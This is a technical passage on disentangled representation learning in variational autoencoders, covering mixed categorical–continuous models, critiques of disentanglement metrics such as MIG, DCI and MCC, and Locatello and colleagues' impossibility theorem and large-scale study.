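The penalty comes from an upper limit on the mismatch between the distribution of categories in use and a uniform distribution. With n categories, the mismatch is at most nP − 1, where P is the probability that two randomly chosen images share a category. If ten categories are equally common, P is 0.1 and the limit is 0. If every image falls into the same one of the ten, P is 1 and the limit is 9. CascadeVAE therefore penalises putting every image in the same category, an uninformative solution that JointVAE's capacity target allows.

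The "cascade" applies to the continuous units, which each start with a β of 10. Training lowers these weights one unit at a time. Total correlation is the sum of the information each unit shares with all the units before it. A unit whose weight has just been lowered reduces the reconstruction error most if it encodes something the earlier units have missed, so this schedule lowers total correlation without estimating it.

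On dSprites, CascadeVAE with six continuous units had an average FactorVAE score of 0.90, while JointVAE averaged 0.75 in the same comparison. The cascade without a categorical unit scored 0.82, and the alternating procedure without the cascade scored 0.80, so both parts contributed. The categorical unit identified 78.8% of shapes, but results varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points and a best run of 99.7%. The improvement was smaller on FashionMNIST, from 51.0% to 56.0%.

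### When style depends on the category

CascadeVAE keeps JointVAE's assumption that continuous factors are independent of the category. Choi, Hwang and Kang (2020) object in *Discond-VAE* that real data often violate this assumption. For example, the size of a moustache depends on gender. Their model has "public" continuous units, which all categories share, and "private" ones, whose distribution depends on the category. The exact version uses the private code of the most probable category, while the approximate version blends the private codes using Gumbel-softmax weights.

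Choi and colleagues built the CondSprites data set to test this. Its 15,360 images show squares that move horizontally and ellipses that move vertically, and both shapes vary in size and rotation. With five continuous units in each model, the exact version averaged 0.96 on a FactorVAE score computed separately for each shape, compared with 0.73 for JointVAE. The exact version was only slightly better than JointVAE at telling the shapes apart, with 61.3% accuracy compared with 59.9%. The approximate version reached 72.4%, and guessing would give 50%.

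On MNIST, one private unit controlled the loop of the 2 and another controlled the middle stroke of the 7. When JointVAE had more categories than it needed, it split digits into extra categories based on very similar differences. Private units can also represent such variation, but using them doesn't settle whether a crossed 7 is a separate kind of 7 or one end of a range.

The extra units gave no advantage on the ordinary dSprites data, where all factors are independent. With four continuous units in each model, JointVAE scored 0.99 on the continuous factors, compared with 0.82 for the exact version and 0.89 for the approximate version.

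Marghi, Gala and Sümbül (2020), in *Mixture Representation Learning with Coupled Autoencoders*, also reject the independence assumption, having found that typical stroke width differs from digit to digit in MNIST. Their model, cpl-mixVAE, trains two or more autoencoders together, giving each a differently altered copy of the same input. The loss penalises them for assigning different categories. Each autoencoder learns its own continuous code, which may depend on the category. The alterations must leave the category unchanged, as a slight rotation of a digit does.

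Marghi and colleagues also tried a much harder problem, using the activity of 5,000 genes in 22,365 neurons that biologists had sorted into 115 types. The table shows how often the categorical unit matched the known class, averaged over ten runs. The JointVAE and CascadeVAE figures for images come from Jeong and Song. The Discond-VAE figures are for the approximate version with two or three private units added.

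| Model | MNIST digits | dSprites shapes | Neuron types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 10.0% | 33.3% | 6.3% |
| JointVAE | 68.6% | 44.8% | 12.5% |
| CascadeVAE | 81.4% | 78.8% | 2.7% |
| Discond-VAE | 72.3% | 42.6% | – |
| cpl-mixVAE | 84.6% | 96.3% | 38.8% |

The chance level for neurons is the score from assigning every cell to the most common type. CascadeVAE scored below it, probably because its penalty favours groups of equal size, whereas the real types ranged from 16 to 1,404 cells. It was also slow because it has to decode every cell 115 times. cpl-mixVAE did much better, but it still assigned most cells to different types than the biologists did. The reference types may account for some of this mismatch, because researchers still dispute whether the differences between these neurons are discrete.

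### Mixed codes in 2025 and 2026

*Joint-stochastic-approximation Autoencoders with Application to Semi-supervised Learning* (2025) keeps the mixed code but trains it without the Gumbel-softmax approximation. On artificial data with 16 clusters, a code of four binary units and one continuous unit recovered all the clusters and the spread around each. Four binary units have exactly 16 settings, so here too the code's design matched the known number of clusters.

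Rudravaram, Zuo and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on brain imaging data in *Characterizing Continuous and Discrete Hybrid Latent Spaces for Structural Connectomes*. They used 5,761 connectomes (maps of the connections between brain regions) from ten combinations of scanner and protocol ("sites"). With Dupont's loss, the model often left the categories unused. Rudravaram and colleagues replaced the capacity targets with a factor λ that rises from 0 to 1 early in training and multiplies μ and ln σ² in the continuous KL term. With this change, the model's ten categories agreed with the ten sites at an adjusted Rand index of 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match.

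This version was flawed because it scaled the values only in the KL term. The decoder still received the full continuous code, which carried almost no penalty early in training. *Unsupervised learning of acquisition variability in structural connectomes* (Rudravaram, Ramadass and colleagues, 2026) instead applies λ to the encoder's output. At λ = 0, every continuous unit is pure noise, so the decoder receives information only from the category.

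The later study covered 7,416 people at 25 sites. It first tested Dupont's separate targets by setting the continuous one to 50, 500 and 2,000 nats. The categories matched the sites reasonably well at 50, but at the higher values the categories merged. With the new schedule and 25 categories, the index was 0.53, significantly higher than for the 2025 version or for standard clustering on the same data. The length of the warm-up hardly affected the result unless the warm-up took up most of training. The schedule removes one setting that needs careful tuning, but the researchers still used the known number of sites to choose the number of categories.

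Scanner effects appeared in the continuous code as well as the categorical unit. When Rudravaram and colleagues plotted this code, it grouped people by site and arranged them by scanner settings. They note that scanner differences dominated the code at the expense of the biological differences they had hoped the continuous units would capture.

A mixed code can also give evidence against categories. Uygar Sümbül, senior author of MMIDAS, the successor to cpl-mixVAE, says in the Allen Institute's *New AI method sheds light on brain cell diversity* that the key question is whether brain cells form discrete categories or a continuum. *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons* (Su, Kosillo and colleagues, 2026) reports applying a coupled-autoencoder model of this kind, along with a conventional clustering method, to 4,743 neurons from a small region of the mouse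 brainstem. A single cluster explained the data best, so the researchers described gene activity by position along one continuous axis. That axis largely followed the cells' physical position from the top of the region to the bottom, although the analysis of gene activity had not used physical position.

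## How disentanglement is scored, and what the scores miss

Most of the model comparisons so far rest on scores that measure how well latent units match known factors with one number, usually between 0 and 1. Some scores are computed by holding one factor fixed and finding which unit changes least, which requires a program that can generate suitable images on demand. Others require only a labelled sample and are computed from a table of how strongly each unit relates to each factor. Both kinds normally use the encoder's means, not the sampled codes.

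### Scores that hold one factor fixed

Higgins and colleagues introduced the β-VAE score together with the model. It works as follows.

1. The program picks a factor at random, such as size, and draws 64 pairs of images. The two images in a pair have the same size but differ at random in everything else.
2. The encoder processes all the images. For each unit, the program takes the absolute difference between the two images in a pair and averages it over the 64 pairs.
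3. A linear classifier receives these averages and predicts which factor was the same within pairs. The score is its accuracy on new batches.

If one unit encodes only size, its average difference is zero whenever size is the shared factor, so the classifier can easily identify that factor.

Kim and Mnih found that the classifier's task can be too easy. One of their β-VAEs used one unit each for horizontal position, vertical position and size, and none for rotation. It still scored 100% when shape was excluded. All three units varied when rotation was the shared factor, so the classifier learned to predict rotation whenever no unit stayed still. A linear classifier can also combine units, so spreading a factor over several of them may not lower the score.

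Their replacement, the FactorVAE score, uses batches of 64 images that share the value of one factor. For each batch, the program divides each unit's variance within the batch by its variance over the whole data set, leaving out units that hardly vary, and records the unit with the lowest ratio. After many batches, it assigns each unit the factor that was fixed most often when that unit had the lowest ratio. The score is the accuracy of these assignments on new batches. The model that ignored rotation could score no more than about 75% here, because its three units would stand for the other three factors, leaving none for rotation.

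The FactorVAE score depends only on which unit varies least. If two units encode position, either one can lead to the correct prediction. A unit that never varies least can mix factors without affecting the score.

### Scores built from a table of units and factors

The mutual information gap (MIG) starts from the mutual information between every unit and every factor. Locatello and colleagues estimate it from 10,000 images after sorting each unit's values into 20 bins. For K factors,

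MIG = (1/K) Σₖ (Aₖ − Bₖ) / H(fₖ)

where Aₖ is the highest mutual information that any unit has with factor k, Bₖ is the second highest, and H(fₖ) is the factor's entropy, the information needed to specify its value. MIG is 1 if, for every factor, one unit determines the value and no other unit carries any information about it.

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which are three separate scores. All three begin by training a predictor, often a set of decision trees, to recover each factor from the whole code. The predictor yields an importance Rᵢₖ for each unit i and factor k. The disentanglement part, DCI-D, first converts each unit's importances into shares:

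pᵢₖ = Rᵢₖ / Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ

It then measures how concentrated those shares are, and averages over units:

Dᵢ = 1 + Σₖ pᵢₖ log pᵢₖ

DCI-D = Σᵢ wᵢ Dᵢ

The logarithm has base K, so Dᵢ is 1 for a unit that is important for only one factor and 0 for a unit that is equally important for all of them. The weight wᵢ is the unit's share of the total importance in the table, so unused units hardly count.

Here is an invented table for two factors and three units. Each entry is the fraction of a factor's entropy that a unit accounts for. To keep the example short, the entries also serve as importances, which in practice are calculated differently.

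| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Size | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

MIG averages the gap between the two highest values in each row. The gap is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 for position and 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 for size, so MIG is 0.40.

DCI-D works down the columns. Units 1 and 3 matter to one factor each, so D is 1 for both. Unit 2 has shares of 6/7 and 1/7, which gives D = 0.41. The column totals are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, out of 2.2 altogether, so

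DCI-D = (0.8 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.41 + 0.7 × 1) / 2.2 = 0.81

The same code therefore gets 0.40 on one score and 0.81 on the other. Most of the difference comes from position, which two units share.

DCI completeness applies the DCI-D calculation to rows, weighting factors instead of units. It is 0.48 here, close to MIG. *LatentVerse* (2026), a toolkit for examining learned codes, still reports all three parts of DCI along with MIG and SAP.

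SAP also uses the gap between the best two units, but it scores each unit by how well that unit alone predicts the factor. The predictors are usually linear, so SAP can miss some nonlinear relationships. If a factor ranges evenly from −1 to 1 and a unit equals its square, the unit determines the factor's magnitude but not its sign, yet a straight line fitted to the data explains none of the factor's variance.

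Research on identifiable factors mostly uses another score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs each factor with a different unit, choosing the pairs that make the average correlation as high as possible:

MCC = (1/K) max Σₖ |corr(fₖ, z₍ₖ₎)|

where z₍ₖ₎ is the unit paired with factor k and the maximum is over all possible pairings. The correlation may be the ordinary kind or one based on ranks, which allows for curved relationships as long as they always rise or always fall. Some papers report R² instead, the share of the factors' variance that a regression on all the units together can explain. R² shows whether the information is present but not whether it is separated. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, reviewed 62 conference papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis, two fields that try to recover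 hidden factors with mathematical guarantees. They found 25 that relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI.

### One unit per factor, or one factor per unit

MIG and SAP are high when only one unit encodes each factor. DCI-D and the FactorVAE score mainly measure the reverse, whether each unit encodes only one factor. It is easy to construct codes that have either property without the other.

MIG and DCI-D can give the same code opposite scores. Suppose a data set has four positions and four sizes, and a single unit takes 16 values, one for each combination, while the other units carry no information. MIG is 1, because only this unit is informative and it determines both factors exactly. DCI-D is 0, because the unit matters equally to position and size. If the code instead has four units, two of them copies of position and two of them copies of size, DCI-D is 1, because no unit mixes factors.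 MIG is 0, because the second-best unit for each factor is as informative as the best.

For someone who wants to read the units, the 16-valued unit is a worse failure than the copies. The copies are redundant, but each has an obvious label. A traversal of the 16-valued unit would be confusing, because position would run through its whole range each time size moved up a step. DCI-D is the better guide to whether each unit can be labelled, but MIG matters more to someone who wants to measure or change a factor through a single number.

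The metrics also disagree, though less sharply, on trained models. Locatello and colleagues compared the traversals of a FactorVAE and a DIP-VAE-I on Shapes3D and judged them about equally disentangled, with the DIP-VAE-I perhaps slightly ahead. The FactorVAE had the higher MIG, 0.66 to 0.33, but the lower DCI-D, 0.77 to 0.94. DIP-VAE-I tends to split factors among units, which would lower its MIG but leave its DCI-D high.

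Some recent work reports scores for both properties. *GDLAM* (2026), which learns codes for robot movements, uses MIG together with Modularity, a score for how far each unit is informative about only one factor. Modularity measures the same property as DCI-D, but it uses the squares of a unit's mutual information values, so small amounts of information about other factors barely lower the score. Unit 2 in the table above would get 0.97 for Modularity, against 0.41 in the DCI-D calculation. InfoMEC, a newer family of scores, also measures the two properties separately.

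### When scores choose different winners

In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025) trained six kinds of model on Shapes3D, with three random seeds each, and computed five scores for every model. The table gives the averages.

| Model | DCI-D | FactorVAE score | MIG | SAP | β-VAE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
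| VAE | 0.669 | 0.766 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.232 |
| β-VAE | 0.805 | 0.871 | 0.169 | 0.224 | 0.230 |
| FactorVAE | 0.749 | 0.802 | 0.071 | 0.091 | 0.238 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.681 | 0.778 | 0.049 | 0.083 | 0.227 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.867 | 0.996 | 0.089 | 0.231 | 0.227 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.424 | 0.226 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.225 |

DIP-VAE-II leads on DCI-D and has a nearly perfect FactorVAE score, but β-VAE's MIG is almost twice as high. One would expect this pattern if each DIP-VAE-II unit were devoted to one factor but several units shared the same factor. Roy and colleagues also name β-VAE as the leader on SAP in their text, but their table has DIP-VAE-II slightly ahead, by 0.231 to 0.224. That gap is much smaller than the standard deviation of 0.076 across DIP-VAE-II's runs, so SAP does not separate the two models.

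Missing DCI-D scores weaken the comparison. DIP-VAE-II's average DCI-D covers only two of the three seeds because the third run returned minus infinity. Roy and colleagues attribute this to unused units. An unused unit has no importance for any factor, so calculating each factor's share of its importance means dividing zero by zero, which a program has to handle separately. The problem was so common on MPI3D that they left DCI-D out.

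For the β-TCVAE row, Roy and colleagues gave all three parts of the KL term a weight of 1, which turns the loss back into the ordinary VAE loss. The first and fourth rows are therefore close to a repeat of the same experiment, and they differ by 0.012 to 0.014 on the first four scores. The gaps between β-VAE and DIP-VAE-II on DCI-D and MIG are several times larger, although three seeds are too few to be confident about them.

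The β-VAE score hardly distinguishes the models. Its values are around 0.23, not far above the 0.17 expected from guessing among six factors. Roy and colleagues attribute this to the coarseness of the score's classification task, but a fault in the implementation seems at least as likely, since Kim and Mnih criticised the score for reaching 100% too easily.

More seeds do not remove the disagreement between metrics. In *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion autoencoders on Shapes3D, with ten seeds per variant. The decoder in these models turns noise into an image in many small steps guided by the code. The variant that changed only how the loss weighted different noise levels had a DCI-D of 0.932, a FactorVAE score of 0.971 and an MIG of 0.399. The full method scored 0.926, 0.991 and 0.353. It was higher on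 the FactorVAE score and lower on the other two, but all three differences are within the spread between seeds.

The gap between scores can be much wider on other data. For Cars3D, Rasal and colleagues list an earlier diffusion model, DisDiff, with a FactorVAE score of 0.976 and a DCI-D of 0.232. Reporting only the FactorVAE score would make the problem look almost solved. Most scores were somewhat correlated across the thousands of models Locatello and colleagues trained, but that is little help in choosing between two good models.

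### Testing the scores on hand-built codes

When a trained model gets a surprising score, the cause could be the model or the score itself. The February 2026 audit by Joshi and colleagues removed this ambiguity by sampling factor values and calculating the code from them with a known formula, so no encoder was trained and the correct result was known in advance. One code rescaled each factor, which every score should rate as perfect. Another used linear mixtures of the factors, which keep all the information but do not separate them. Most tests used five factors and 1,000 samples. The audit does not cover discrete factors or encoders that add random noise, so it applies to β-VAE and JointVAE only by analogy.

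#### Correlated factors

A score should depend on the code, not on how the factors are distributed. But MCC depends heavily on that distribution. As the factors became more correlated, the MCC of a code that mixed them rose as high as 0.97, almost the same as for a perfect code.

A case with two factors shows why. Suppose two units both contain the sum of the factors, and nothing else. If the factors have equal variance and correlation ρ, each unit's correlation with each factor is

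√((1 + ρ) / 2)

If a unit encodes the sum of two factors with equal variance, its correlation with each factor is 0.71 when the factors are independent and 0.97 when the correlation between them is ρ = 0.9. The unit computes the same sum in both cases and doesn't separate the factors. Its correlation with each factor is higher in the second case because two factors that nearly always move together can each be predicted well from their sum.

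MIG errs in the opposite direction, scoring the perfect code too low. That code should get 1, but it got about 0.8 with independent factors and about 0.2 at a correlation of 0.99. When size and position are correlated, the unit that holds size also carries information about position, so the gap between the two units most informative about position narrows. DCI-D was more stable against correlation but fell almost to zero for every mixed code in the test, so a low DCI-D could mean that the information is either mixed or missing.

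Outside artificial data sets, factors are usually correlated. In photographs of faces, for example, hair length and gender are related, so a high MCC would be weak evidence that a model had separated the factors, and a low MIG would be weak evidence that it hadn't.

#### More units than factors

Experiments with β-VAE commonly use ten units for five or six factors. With twice as many units as factors, MCC and DCI-D still distinguished mixed codes from separated ones, but the scores became misleading as the number of units grew. For a linearly mixed code, DCI-D rose from about 0.42 at 1.5 units per factor to about 0.80 at ten units per factor. One likely reason is that a large collection of mixtures will include a few dominated by a single factor, and the predictor can rely on those.

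MCC had the opposite problem with codes that gave each factor its own group of units. An angle, for example, can be stored as its sine and cosine, which avoids a jump between 359° and 0°. Both numbers are needed to determine the angle, and they contain no other information, but MCC can match the angle with only one of them. MCC dropped from about 0.85 with two units per factor to about 0.65 with ten, while DCI-D correctly stayed near 1. Rotation in dSprites is an angle, so a score that allows only one unit per factor may penalise a sensible representation of it.

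#### Random codes

A code made of random numbers should score close to 0. With as many units as factors, its MCC was about 0.3 when there were ten samples per unit, 0.5 with five, 0.83 with two and 0.95 with one. MCC picks the best pairing from all the correlations in the sample, and in a small sample some of them will be large by chance. For m units and n samples, Joshi and colleagues derive a rough lower limit of

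√(2 ln m / n)

They conclude that MCC is unreliable with fewer than about ten samples per unit, but their formula does not support a fixed ratio. At ten samples per unit, the limit is 0.21 with ten units but only 0.04 with 1,000 units. Their safer recommendation is to score a random code of the same size on the same number of samples and report that score next to the real one.

DCI-D was also inflated in small samples, though less, and it needed around 500 samples to settle. R² stayed near 0. The inflation matters when people have to label the data by hand, but not much for dSprites, where a program can supply 10,000 labelled images for a ten-unit code.

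#### Missing factors

Joshi and colleagues also built codes that reproduced some of the factors perfectly and left out the rest. With ten independent factors, MCC stayed at 1.0 even when the code kept only one, because MCC averages only over matched pairs. R² fell in proportion to the number of factors kept, to about 0.1 when only one remained.

The results for DCI-D are inconsistent. Joshi and colleagues prove that it approaches 1 as the sample grows, however many factors are missing, because a missing factor gets no importance from any unit and so drops out of the weighted average. The paper's overview reports perfect DCI-D with nine of ten factors missing. In the experiment, however, DCI-D declined steadily as more factors went missing. The choice of predictor may explain the difference. The proof assumes that the predictor assigns no importance to useless units, but common decision-tree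 software scales the importances for each factor to add up to 1 even if the predictions are worthless. A missing factor can therefore still make the remaining units look mixed.

R² and the informativeness part of DCI detect what the code leaves out, which DCI-D was not meant to do. If a paper reports only DCI-D or MCC, readers can't tell how much of the data the code describes.

### Why the true factors may not be unique

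Whether leaving out a factor loses anything depends on how the factors are related. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with an electrical circuit in which a current flows through a resistor. Sensors record the circuit, and four quantities affect the readings: temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. Each can be measured separately, but two physical laws connect them:

R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀))

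V = IR

Here R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α describes how strongly the material's resistance changes with temperature. Take a resistor with R₀ = 100 ohms at 20°C and α = 0.004 per degree. At 45°C its resistance is 110 ohms, so a current of 0.2 amperes requires 22 volts. In this example, temperature and current determine resistance and voltage. Any other pair of these four quantities would also determine the remaining two, except temperature and resistance, because each can be calculated from the other.

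Only two of the four listed factors can vary freely, so a code with one unit for temperature and one for current is complete. A code with a unit for each of the four quantities is also correct, and a model with no built-in knowledge of Ohm's law might well learn that code. Joshi and colleagues argue that the right level of description depends on what the code is for and can't be determined from the code itself.

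Computing a disentanglement score, however, requires choosing one list of factors. The two-unit code gets a perfect score against temperature and current, but it looks partly entangled against resistance and voltage, because voltage depends on both units. The ball on the field posed the same problem with fewer quantities, since its position could be given by x and y or by distance and angle.

In the audit, R² and DCI-D stayed near 1 when the omitted factor was a function of one other factor, as resistance is of temperature. When the omitted factor depended on two others together, as voltage does, no score showed that the omission was harmless. DCI-D can also fall below 1 for the four-unit code, even though each unit matches exactly one quantity, because the temperature unit predicts resistance too.

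### All of these scores need known factors

MIG, DCI-D, SAP and MCC require labels for every factor in the sample. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores require control over the factors, or a data set large and complete enough to supply images that match in one factor and differ in the others. But β-VAE and its successors are meant for data without such labels. Locatello and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labels to choose a model by its score could have used them in training, and should then compare the result with supervised methods.

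Some real data come with measurements that can stand in for factors. *GDLAM* scores its codes on 5,000 recorded robot movements, each described by six numbers for the motion of the robot's hand and one for its gripper. More often, the labels are whatever somebody decided to record. Roy and colleagues used ten yes-or-no attributes as the factors for CelebA. All six models had a DCI-D of 0.10 or less, and the ordinary VAE scored highest. The codes may be entangled, but the low scores may be due as much to the choice of labels, because attributes such as "male" and "no beard" are strongly dependent on each other and ten such labels describe a photograph very incompletely.

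When the true factors are unknown, researchers have to judge disentanglement by inspecting latent traversals. Kim and Mnih considered traversals useful for spotting failures but too subjective and slow for comparing methods, since a fair comparison would cover many images, seeds and stages of training. They called for a score that doesn't require known factors, and proposed checking it against the existing scores that do. Tests with people address a separate question, which is whether people understand the latent units.

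The missing labels matter most to scientists who are looking for unknown properties. A unit that tracked such a property would be unrelated to the listed factors. Removing it would not change MIG, and DCI-D would give it almost no weight, so neither score would distinguish it from a unit that encoded only noise.

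## The impossibility theorem and the study of 12,000 models

β-VAE and its successors train on unlabelled data, but it takes labels to check whether their codes match the true factors. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) asked whether unlabelled data could ever be enough. They proved that without further assumptions it can't, and then trained more than 12,000 models to find out how reliable the methods were in practice.

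### The theorem and its simplest case

Let z = (z₁, …, z_d) be two or more independent factors with a joint density p(z) = ∏ p(zᵢ). The theorem states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f from the possible values of z onto themselves such that

- ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, at almost every point
- f(z) has the same distribution as z.

One can always scramble the factors, without changing the distribution, so that every new variable depends on every old one.

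The easy case is the 45° rotation of two standard normal factors. Suppose z₁ is the horizontal position of a blob and z₂ its vertical position, and a program g turns them into an image x = g(z₁, z₂). Define

v₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

**The rotation doesn't change the distribution of the factors.** The density of z is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation preserves distances (v₁² + v₂² = z₁² + z₂²) and areas, so v has the same density, and v₁ and v₂ are also independent standard normals.

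Solving for the original factors gives z₁ = (v₁ − v₂)/√2 and z₂ = (v₁ + v₂)/√2. A second program can take v₁ and v₂, use these formulas to recover z₁ and z₂, and then apply g. It produces every image with the same probability as the first program.

**Every new variable mixes both factors.** All four derivatives of v with respect to z are 1/√2 or −1/√2, so moving the blob right by 1 raises v₁ by 0.71 and lowers v₂ by 0.71.

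Someone who sees only the images can't tell which program made them. A code that matches either z or v is entangled with respect to the other. More images don't help, because each image is equally likely under both programs. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with supervised methods such as nearest-neighbour classification, for which unlimited labelled data is enough.

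### Factors that are not normally distributed

The rotation works directly only because the normal density is round. Two factors that are uniform between 0 and 1 fill a square, and turning the square by 45° gives a diamond, so the change would be visible in the distribution. The general proof avoids this by rotating somewhere else:

1. Replace each factor's value by the probability that the factor is at or below it. The results are uniform between 0 and 1.
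2. Convert each uniform variable to a standard normal one with the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution.
3. Apply a rotation or reflection whose matrix has no zero entries. There are infinitely many of these.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

With two uniform factors and a 45° rotation, the point (0.5, 0.5) stays where it is. Raising the first factor to 0.9 moves the scrambled point to (0.82, 0.18), so changing one factor changes both coordinates. The scrambled points still fill the square evenly.

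The theorem assumes independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent ones. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) proved a related result without assuming independence. They showed that a model with a single fixed prior is not identifiable, whatever form the prior takes. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues also assumes a density, so it does not cover factors with only a few separate values, and guarantees exist for some quantised factors.

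The theorem's central idea is older than the VAE. Independent component analysis tries to recover independent signals from a mixture of them. This is possible for linear mixtures if the signals are not normally distributed, but Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that it is generally impossible for nonlinear mixtures. Locatello and colleagues credit this result and describe their own contribution as an explicit construction in which every new variable mixes every factor.

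### What the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that no method trained only on unlabelled data is guaranteed to find a disentangled code for every possible generator, because for each generator on which the method succeeds, there is another that produces identical images and on which it fails.

The theorem does not rule out success on particular data. For example, a method that always represents position along the horizontal and vertical axes rather than the two diagonals would succeed on dSprites, but it would fail on the same images if the program that drew them had used diagonal settings. Success therefore requires a method with an inductive bias and data that suit that bias, as some benchmarks suit β-VAE's. Experiments are needed to find out how often a method will fail on the data people actually use, since the theorem gives no estimate.

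### Training 12,600 models

Locatello and colleagues compared six methods: β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, the two variants of DIP-VAE, and AnnealedVAE, their name for the model with a rising capacity target. They tested each method at six regularisation strengths, the values of the setting that controls its penalty. For β-VAE, β was 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 16. They trained every combination with 50 random seeds on each of seven data sets, for a total of 12,600 models (6 × 6 × 50 × 7). Every model had ten latent units and the same convolutional encoder and decoder.

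Four of the data sets were dSprites, Shapes3D, Cars3D and SmallNORB. The other three were new versions of dSprites, with randomly coloured shapes (Color-dSprites), a noisy background (Noisy-dSprites) or patches of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream* behind the shape (Scream-dSprites). The six scores were the β-VAE score, the FactorVAE score, MIG, DCI-D, SAP and Modularity. Repeating the study would take about two and a half years on a single graphics processor of the time.

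#### Method, settings and luck

On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% was due to the random seed, which determines details including the networks' starting weights. No method was consistently the best, and on Cars3D a good run with a bad setting often beat a bad run with a good setting.

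The results vary widely between data sets, which the averages don't show. The table below breaks down the variance in DCI-D. The middle column shows how much more of the variance strength explains once the method is known.

| Data set | Method | Regularisation strength | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 41% | 36% | 23% |
| Color-dSprites | 39% | 41% | 20% |
| Noisy-dSprites | 21% | 21% | 58% |
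| Scream-dSprites | 50% | 24% | 26% |
| Shapes3D | 21% | 57% | 22% |
| Cars3D | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| SmallNORB | 71% | 18% | 11% |

Locatello and colleagues conclude that the method matters less than the settings and the seed. This is true of the two combined, but on average the method explained more of the variance than the strength did (37% against 22%), and on SmallNORB it explained most of it. These shares also depend on which strengths they tested, and a wider range would probably have given the strength a larger share.

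A single bad method can make the choice of method explain much of the variance in a score, so a large share doesn't show that any one method is good. On Scream-dSprites, the choice of method explained 89% of the variance in the β-VAE score, perhaps largely because AnnealedVAE performed poorly on that data set.

#### Choosing a model without labels

The variation between runs would matter less if one could train many models and keep the best. But the disentanglement scores all require labels, so Locatello and colleagues looked for a way to choose the best model without labels.

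The study found no regularisation strength that worked well everywhere. It also tested four quantities that need no labels: the reconstruction error, the KL term, the lower bound on ln p(x) and the total correlation of the sampled codes. Some correlated with some disentanglement scores on some data sets, but not consistently enough to be used for choosing a model.

One could also tune a method on labeled data and reuse the settings elsewhere. To simulate this, the researchers took the method and strength that scored highest for one seed, then compared a new run at those settings with a randomly chosen model. The table shows how often, over 10,000 trials, the new run did at least as well. A random choice would do so about half the time.

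| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Only the top left figure is well above chance, and it requires labels for the data set of interest. Even then, the tuned model did worse than a randomly chosen one about one time in five, because good settings can still produce a bad run. Settings transferred well from dSprites to Color-dSprites, but those two data sets differ only in colour. In the longer version of the study, Locatello and colleagues added MPI3D and trained over 14,000 models, and the bottom right figure was even closer to chance, at 52.7%. Their commentary mentions a heuristic by Duan and colleagues, which they had not tested, that selects models by how stable their results are.

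#### Agreement between scores

All the scores except Modularity correlated with one another, strongly on dSprites, Color-dSprites and Scream-dSprites and mildly on the other data sets. The β-VAE score correlated most closely with the FactorVAE score, and MIG with DCI-D.

The agreement between MIG and DCI-D is surprising because they measure different properties. Locatello and colleagues suggest that the two properties may tend to occur together in the codes that VAEs learn.

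#### Disentanglement and the need for labels

One argument for disentangled codes is that later tasks should need fewer labelled examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to recover the factors from the codes, using between 10 and 10,000 labelled images. They measured efficiency as the accuracy with 100 labels divided by the accuracy with 10,000.

Models with higher disentanglement scores were not reliably more efficient. The main exception was Shapes3D, where models with a high DCI-D or MIG were more efficient when the classifier was a set of decision trees. Disentanglement was related to accuracy more often than to efficiency, especially on the versions of dSprites, but this might only be because codes with high scores contained more information about the factors.

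The efficiency measure gives a high ratio to a code that is nearly useless with both 100 and 10,000 labels, which is why some AnnealedVAE models on Scream-dSprites looked efficient. The test also provides little evidence about what a well-disentangled code could do, because the methods seldom produced one. It covered only one kind of task, on synthetic images with independent factors. Locatello and colleagues did not test whether the codes were easier to interpret.

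### Why the mean codes became more correlated

In β-VAE and β-TCVAE, a higher β lowered the total correlation of the sampled codes but raised it for the mean codes, which are the ones people normally read. The total correlation of the mean codes stayed low in DIP-VAE-I, which applies its penalty to them.

Bonheme and Grzes (2021) traced the discrepancy to unused units in *Be More Active!* They divide units into three kinds:

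- An active unit has a small σ for every image, so its sampled value is close to its mean.
- A passive unit has collapsed: its mean is near 0 and its σ is near 1 for every image.
- A mixed unit is active for some images and passive for others.

A passive unit's means are close to zero but still vary slightly. In a β-VAE trained on dSprites with β = 8, one passive unit's means stayed within about 0.03 of zero. Correlation does not depend on scale, so even variation this small can raise the total correlation.

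Suppose the means of an active unit have a standard deviation of about 1, those of a passive unit have a standard deviation of 0.01, and the correlation between them is 0.9. If both are normally distributed, the total correlation of the means is −½ ln(1 − 0.9²), or 0.83 nats. Sampling adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the passive unit, which cuts the correlation to about 0.009 and the total correlation to 0.00004 nats. Raising β makes more units passive, so the gap between the total correlation of the means and that of the samples grows.

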